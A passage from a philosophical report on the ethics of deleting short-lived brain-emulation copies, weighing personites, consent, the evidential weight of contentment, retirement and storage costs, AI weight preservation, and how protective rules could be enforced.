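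Suppose one future has a trillion lives worth one unit each and another has ten billion lives worth 50 units each. The first has twice the total, but the critic would presumably choose the second. Parfit thought it repugnant that a large enough population of lives barely worth living could be better than a population of excellent ones. Hanson's comparison is easier to accept than the one Parfit objected to, because Hanson adds the ems to the humans without making the humans' lives worse.

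Hanson expects competition to favour uploads that love life, and this love of life makes their deletion harder to judge. Such a copy would probably enjoy its hour more than most people would, which increases total pleasure. But it would also want another hour more strongly, so deletion would frustrate a stronger desire.

### Short-lived beings inside ordinary lives

If an hour-old copy has interests of its own, parts of Ana's life might have interests too. The philosopher Mark Johnston raised this problem in two papers in 2016 and 2017. Many philosophers, including Lewis, think that people have earlier and later parts. One part of Ana, for example, ends at noon today. Until noon, it thinks and feels everything she does. Johnston calls such a part a "personite".

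If Ana had died at noon, that same stretch of thought and feeling would have been the last part of a person's life and would have mattered morally. Johnston argues that it can't matter less just because more life follows it. But if he is right, ordinary planning looks like exploitation. When Ana spends a boring morning at work to earn a free afternoon, the personite that ends at noon does the work and never gets the reward.

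Adding up the interests of personites would also give absurd results. An hour contains 1,830 stretches that start and end on a minute. A pain in the first minute falls within 60 of these, and one in the thirtieth minute falls within 930. Counting each pain once would solve this, as it did for the headache at breakfast, but it wouldn't answer the complaint that one being does the work and another gets the afternoon off.

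Alex Kaiserman replied in *Stage Theory and the Personite Problem* (2019) that Johnston's argument succeeds only if people are extended in time and made of many temporal parts. On stage theory, each of us is a momentary stage. "Ana will be free this afternoon" means that a later stage, related to her in the right way, is free then. So the stage at work in the morning will enjoy the afternoon in the same sense that anyone enjoys anything later, and no separate person ends at noon and misses it. Some philosophers object that a momentary stage is too brief to think or want anything.

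If Kaiserman is right, a copy that really stops at 10:00 is in a different position from the morning part of an ordinary day, because nothing continues from it and so no later stage can make up for its work. Someone who defends spurs by saying that a part of each of us ends every hour overlooks this difference. They could answer that Ana at 10:01 is similar enough to count as the copy's later stage, but she is only its copy-sibling.

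### Is contentment good evidence?

If most ems think it is good to be an em, as Hanson expects, their employers would presumably be happy to publicise this. But how much we can infer about the ems' welfare from their opinion depends on how the employers selected them.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for scanning. A hundred would enjoy working as short-lived copies and say so, another hundred would hate it but never complain, and 800 would hate it and complain. An employer tests copies of all of them and keeps only the 200 who don't complain. This selection does some good, because it raises the share who enjoy their hours from a tenth to a half. But all the remaining workers say that life is good, including the half who are miserable.

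Copying makes this kind of evidence even weaker. If the employer picks one of the 200 and makes a million copies of that person, all million will report contentment. Their reports all come from the same person's habits of reporting, so together they provide little more evidence than one report. In this example, there is still a 50% chance that all million copies are miserable.

Choosing ems by their output would favor happy ones only if unhappy workers do worse work, and Hanson's own review of slavery gives reasons to doubt that they do. He thinks plantation slaves probably produced more under threat of pain, even though they were worse off. He also notes that people can feel a lot of pain and still lead long, productive lives.

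Eagerness isn't a reliable sign of pleasure. In 2003, Susana Peciña, Kent Berridge and colleagues studied mutant mice with unusually high levels of dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. The mice went after a sweet reward more eagerly than normal mice, but their facial reactions to a sweet taste showed no extra pleasure. An employer who selected or adjusted ems for their eagerness to work might get workers who wanted the next task but didn't enjoy it.

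Contentment can be real even when it results from selection. If an employer chose someone who loves reviewing contracts, a hedonist has no reason to discount that person's pleasure. *Sour Grapes* (Jon Elster, 1983) discusses people who talk themselves out of wanting what they can't have, and we may suspect that those people have lost something. An em who has always loved contracts hasn't given anything up, but an outsider would have trouble telling this em from one who merely never complains.

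Ana's clan could secretly keep a few randomly chosen copies running past 10:00 and ask them about their hour. They would remember 9:59, when they still expected deletion, and would no longer have to stay calm to finish the job. An em from another clan could also read the surface of a copy's mind, if Hanson is right that this will be possible. If that em had not been selected for calm, it might recognise dread that the copy had never mentioned.

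Letting copies stop early would be less informative. A copy that hated its work might carry on until 10:00 anyway, because stopping would only bring its deletion forward.

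## Can a copy consent to its own deletion, and what protections could it have?

Ana agrees at 8:59 to have a copy of herself made that will review a contract and be deleted at 10:00. The copy remembers agreeing, but by 9:59 it may want to go on. If it does, somebody has to decide whether that wish or the earlier agreement counts.

### Whose agreement counts

Ana's agreement alone is a weak justification for deleting the copy. People can't normally consent to somebody else's death, and from 9:00 the copy is a separate mind. Ana also gets the finished report, while the copy is deleted. And she is poorly informed, because she turned out to be the original in every branching she remembers, so she has no memory of being the copy that gets deleted.

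The copy's memory of agreeing carries more weight. One mind made the agreement before 9:00, and the copy continues that mind as fully as Ana does. If branching cancelled promises, an em could escape a debt by copying itself. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, the Oxford philosopher Anders Sandberg asks whether a contract would apply to both copies of someone who signed it, and whether every copy would be to blame for what the original did before the copying. It seems sensible to assume at first that promises pass to all of the promiser's successors, though a client who ordered one contract review couldn't demand a second from the copy.

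The copy did agree to be deleted, but some agreements are easier to withdraw from than others. A borrower who regrets a loan still owes the money, while a patient who consents to an operation can change their mind on the way to the theatre, and the surgeon has to stop. Deletion takes more from the copy than an operation takes from most patients, so the copy should be at least as free to change its mind.

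*FAQ on LoadBear's Instrument of Precommitment* (2015), a work of fiction, adopts roughly this rule. It explains a legal document that governs the many copies of an emulated mind called LoadBear. The document treats rolling a running copy back to an earlier state as much the same as deleting it, and requires the prior consent of that particular copy.

### Directives and contracts

Some people make decisions for a later self who may object. In an advance directive, a patient tells doctors how to treat her if she becomes unable to decide. Ronald Dworkin argued in *Life's Dominion* (1993) that doctors should follow a directive refusing treatment even if the patient now has dementia and seems happy, because the earlier person could judge what made her life as a whole go well. Rebecca Dresser replied that doctors should look after the patient in front of them, who may no longer care about those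 earlier values. In 2016, a Dutch doctor ended the life of a woman with advanced dementia who had asked for this in writing. The doctor had put a sedative in her coffee, and her family held her down when she moved. The Dutch Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that a doctor may act on such a written request.

These cases all concern patients who can no longer decide for themselves, but the copy at 9:59 is as capable as Ana was at 8:59, and it knows more than she did about being the copy. So even under Dworkin's argument, Ana's earlier wishes have no authority over it. Terror might occasionally leave a copy unable to think, but hospitals don't treat an ordinary fear of death as incapacity.

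Contracts bind people who are still competent, within limits. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people can't use their freedom to sell themselves into slavery, because the sale would destroy the freedom that justifies letting them choose. English and American courts won't force a singer who breaks a contract to sing, but they may make her pay damages. The copy has no money for damages, but its clan does. Hanson suggested in 1994 that the law could hold all copies responsible for what any one of them did, and that families of copies could insure themselves against the fines. On this model, if a copy refused to end, the system would keep it running and bill Ana's clan. Ana would then have good reason to make copies only when she expected them to agree at the end.

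Hanson's own arrangement, in which a copy starts with agreed resources and ends when it can't pay, is more like a lease. A landlord may evict a tenant who stops paying and doesn't owe him a home for life. But an evicted tenant can stay somewhere else, while an evicted copy stops running. The comparison would be fairer if the owner of the hardware had to save a snapshot first, since the copy would then lose its hardware without being destroyed.

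### Existing only because of the deal

Ana might say that the copy has no right to complain. She would never have made it without being able to delete it, and its hour was pleasant, so it is no worse off than if it had never existed.

In 1982 the philosopher Gregory Kavka described a case that challenges this argument. In a society that allows slavery, a slaveholder offers a couple who weren't planning to have children $50,000 to produce a child who will be his slave. Suppose the child's life is hard but worth living. The child wouldn't exist without the deal, so by Ana's reasoning it can't complain about being a slave. Most people think the child can complain, and that it can certainly demand its freedom now.

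Ana's argument treats creating the copy and deleting it an hour later as a single act. Creating the copy may not have harmed it, but by 10:00 its existence no longer depends on the deal, and deleting it needs its own justification. If parents had a child on the understanding that they would kill it when it turned ten, the ten good years would not justify the killing.

The argument is stronger as a defence of a general rule allowing deletion. If the law forbade deletion, Ana would stop making copies, and thousands of pleasant hours would never happen. That counts against a ban if possible people matter, and Hanson has argued publicly about whether they do.

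### The exchange with James Hughes

The bioethicist James Hughes attacked Hanson's 1994 article in his book *Citizen Cyborg* (2004). The two men argued about it by email in 2006, and a journal published the exchange as Hanson and Hughes (2007), *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"*. Hughes wanted governments to limit how many copies uploads could make, and said such limits would violate nobody's rights because only existing people have rights. Hanson replied that creating someone whose life is worth living is a good deed, and that he is grateful to the people who created him. He concluded that preventing vast numbers of uploads from existing counts against such limits, although he accepted that other considerations might outweigh it.

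Under Hughes's principle, the copy would have no claim at 8:59 and full rights at 9:00. Hanson's principle would give some weight to the spurs that a ban would prevent, but the existing copy would still have its claims.

Hanson also told Hughes that copies will diverge quickly enough that we should mostly treat them separately, not as clans. He was discussing which uploads count as poor, and a copy that lasts an hour may not diverge as much as he had in mind. Still, if a copy is separate enough to have its own claim to income, it is awkward to describe it, once deleted, as a part of Ana that she chooses not to remember. Hughes agreed about divergence, except where many bodies shared one consciousness, but he was less sure about short-lived copies. He would have liked to send one to work while he stayed home to read and cook. But he noted that the duplicates in *Kiln People* still wonder whether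 they have a right to life, and he took this as a reason to introduce such copies cautiously.

Hughes also proposed labour laws, including a working week of at most 50 hours and a rule that uploads must use at least 30% of their computing time for their own enrichment. The 50-hour cap would make spurs more attractive, on this report's earlier figures. A lasting worker would run for 168 hours to do 50 hours of work, so an hour's work would cost 3.36c instead of 2.33c. A spur never lives long enough to reach the cap, so an hour of its work would still cost c.

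The 30% rule would have the opposite effect. A spur would have to run for 1.43 hours to do an hour's work, which would leave it about 26 minutes to itself. A lasting worker would already comply if sleep and days off counted. The spur's cost advantage would then fall from a factor of 2.33 to 1.63.

### Voluntary slavery and casual death

In one version of Hanson's scenario, ems can veto being copied, which he thinks would make them feel that they own their existence more fully. They agree to a copy's terms before it exists, and he expects them usually to have a right to suicide. The veto and the terms protect Ana at 8:59. The right to suicide lets her copy end its life before 10:00 but doesn't let it live past then. That right would be more useful to a retired copy that faced centuries of life it didn't want.

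Nick Bostrom warned in *Superintelligence* (2014) that employers might find or shape minds willing to work as slaves and then copy them, and that deletion might become routine. The discussion is in chapter 11, under the heading "Voluntary slavery, casual death".

Shulman and Bostrom returned to these frequent deaths in 2020, describing minds that are psychologically mature but recently created, and that could live for a very long time but will soon end unless somebody pays for them. If it is a great loss to die young, or unfair when others live long lives, these minds have an especially strong claim to more time or to compensation. If death is also bad in itself, apart from the life it takes away, shorter lives add to the harm because they mean more deaths. A computer that runs hour-long spurs one after another ends about 8,766 of them a year. Compensation would be hard to arrange because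 a copy can't spend anything after its hour ends. The clan would have to improve the hour itself or give the money to somebody the copy chose.

In discussing voluntary slavery, Bostrom and Shulman's *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023) tentatively suggests that nobody should use a digital mind for work without its informed consent, if it can give it. They doubt that this is enough, because a designer could build a mind to consent, or one unusually compliant person could make enough copies of themselves to form an enormous exploited class. When minds are selected in these ways, their consent is weaker evidence that their treatment is acceptable, and so is their contentment.

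Bostrom and Shulman therefore add conditions that don't depend on the worker's agreement. Whoever creates a mind should make it likely to approve of having been created, and should avoid creating one likely to be miserable, even if it would approve. *Digital Minds*, a forum post on research questions about such minds, suggests that creating sophisticated conscious beings merely to serve humans could be a kind of moral tragedy, even if the beings consented enthusiastically.

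Existing research ethics also limits what consent can permit. Sandberg told Live Science that it is an open question whether an em may volunteer for a painful or lethal experiment if the suffering copy will be deleted and a backup restored. Under current views on self-experimentation it may not, because some things are never acceptable for the sake of science. He thinks such "partial deaths" seem less bad than ordinary ones, and points out that views about acceptable risk have changed before.

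### What retirement would cost

A clan could avoid deleting its copies by reusing the same one. Ana's system would pause the copy at 10:00 and restart it for the next day's contract. But the copy would soon need sleep and days off, and the clan would lose the 1.33c an hour it saved by using spurs.

Slow retirement costs much less per copy, but the total grows as retirees accumulate. Suppose Ana runs at human speed, makes ten spurs a day, and retires each at a thousandth of her speed, which costs a thousandth as much as running her. After 100 days, her 1,000 retirees together cost as much as she does, so her bill has doubled. After a year, it is 4.65 times the original. It keeps rising for as long as she makes spurs and the retirees want to continue.

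The retirees get little for this money. After 100 days, the oldest has experienced only 2.4 hours of retirement. An hour of experience costs the same at any speed, so slowing a copy down only postpones the expense. If the retirees ran at a millionth of Ana's speed, her bill would take about 274 years to double, but each retiree would experience only about 32 seconds a year.

The clan could instead put money into a fund whenever it made a spur, and pay for the spur's retirement from the returns. A retiree running at a thousandth of human speed costs 0.024c a day. If investments doubled every month, which is possible in the fast-growing economy that Hanson expects, a fund of about 1.04c would support one retiree indefinitely. The clan saved 1.33c by using the spur, so it would still come out ahead after paying for the fund. If investments grew by 5% a year, the fund would have to be about 180c,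 far more than the spur had saved.

Hanson is right that slow retirement is very cheap for one copy over a short period, but promising every spur an open-ended retirement would be cheap only if the economy grew very fast. Even then, a rival clan that deleted its spurs could charge less. Retirement would probably remain rare unless the law required it or originals refused to make copies without it.

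### Is a stored copy any better off?

Storage avoids most of this expense. On Hanson's 1994 figure, a snapshot takes 125 terabytes, so 1,000 of them would take 125 petabytes. Copies that started from the same snapshot would still have much in common, so storing only their differences might take far less space. If Ana can afford a snapshot of herself every five subjective minutes, she makes 288 a day, and ten more would add about 3.5%. But she would have to keep the snapshots of her copies, while she could overwrite her own old ones.

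If somebody restarts the copy in ten years, storage has saved its life. If nobody ever does, the copy loses exactly as much future as it would have lost through deletion, so on the deprivation account storage has not helped it. Storage is therefore worth something to the copy only if there is a real chance of revival. In the earlier example, ten years of retirement were worth 5.5 units to the copy, so a 1% chance of getting them would be worth 0.055 units, several hundred times as much as another pleasant hour. But it is hard to see who would pay to revive the 700th nearly identical lawyer from the same spring, and if Ana's clan has no intention of reviving anyone, it is offering storage only to keep copies calm.

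A stored copy could also be revived in terrible conditions. Hanson warned in 1994 that pirates who stole a single copy of an upload might torture millions of copies of it into working as slaves. A copy that distrusted its clan's security could reasonably prefer deletion, so a right to suicide should include the right to have one's snapshots erased.

BioEdge reports that Sandberg has asked whether stored emulations could demand to be run from time to time. If each had a right to one hour a year, the 3,650 copies that Ana stored in a year would add about 42% to her annual running costs, and each further year's copies would add as much again. Gizmodo reports that Sandberg also asked whether an emulation has a right to live in real time, so that it can deal properly with people outside the computer. Such a right would make slow retirement unlawful unless the copy agreed.

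In *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel imagines a villain who secretly deletes the backup of an AI person called Shriya. The villain wrongs her by putting her at risk, even if she never needs the backup. Shriya is still running, so her backup is a kind of insurance, but the copy's snapshot is all that is left of its last hour, and losing it would end any chance of revival. Schwitzgebel also asks whether the public should pay for storage for those who can't afford it.

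Bostrom and Shulman also suggest storing the states of early AI systems so that people can later compensate the systems for restrictions imposed for safety. In November 2025, the AI company Anthropic committed to preserving the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of its publicly released models. The commitment is company policy, not a legal duty. *Model weight preservation* calls it a good precedent but argues that the case for it as a direct benefit to the models is weaker than it may seem. Every conversation with a model starts from the same weights, so keeping them is like keeping Ana's 9:00 snapshot, which preserves nothing unique to one copy's hour. *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) counts wrongful destruction among ten challenges to making AI development both safe and fair to the systems.

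### Rules and how to enforce them

The most direct protection would be a right to refuse deletion. Somebody independent of the clan would ask each copy shortly before 10:00 whether it agreed to be deleted, and any copy that refused would get slow retirement at the clan's expense. If a retirement fund cost 1.04c, Ana could afford this even if every copy refused. If it cost 180c, the saving from spurs would disappear once more than about one copy in 135 refused. At that price, clans would have a strong incentive to copy only people who never refuse, so the right would protect copies best in a fast-growing economy, where retirement funds would be cheap.

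A ban on deletion would go further. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposes judging the treatment of emulated animals by analogy with biological ones. BioEdge quotes him applying similar reasoning to people, saying that if we may not pull the plug on a biological human, we may not do it to the emulation either. He sees that this could leave researchers with many damaged emulations that need expensive hardware and have no realistic chance of a cure. A ban would put Ana in much the same position, except that the copies would be healthy.

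Bostrom and Shulman favour regulation to prevent anyone from creating digital minds that won't have adequately good lives, whether because of how others treat them or because of how they are made. A universal basic income would also require limits on copying almost immediately, since anyone could multiply the number of claimants overnight. Voting would too, unless one person, one vote were replaced. Hughes wondered about a legislature with two chambers, one representing personalities and the other bodies, so that a clan of copies would count once in the first and many times in the second.

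Hanson told Hughes that such rules would be hard to enforce. In his example, an upload costs $1 a year to run, but regulation has raised the legal wage to $100. Someone starting a business with 10,000 workers would pay $1,000,000 a year to hire them legally, but only $10,000, plus the cost of hiding the computers, to run 10,000 hidden copies of himself. The copies presumably wouldn't complain. To stop him, a government might have to inspect every computer that could run an upload efficiently, and it would need every other country to cooperate. Hughes agreed that this would take global governance. He thought cheaper surveillance could make enforcement affordable, and that voters should decide how much surveillance to accept.

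Short-lived copies are even easier to hide, because the evidence can be gone within the hour. A copy on somebody else's hardware also can't leave or call for help. Chomanski argues in *Sims and Vulnerability* (2022) that the vulnerability of emulated minds is more a matter of designing institutions than of individual ethics. Ana's case supports this, because however kind she is, her copy has no protection if the hardware's owner secretly keeps it running.

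Bostrom and Shulman accept that society would have to monitor private computers, and they suggest something like child protection services. To preserve privacy, a digital inspector could do the job of Hanson's police spurs and forget each visit after reporting on it. If it forgot by returning to an earlier snapshot, each inspection would end in a rollback. Under LoadBear's rules, a rollback is much the same as deletion, so the inspector would itself need to consent each time.
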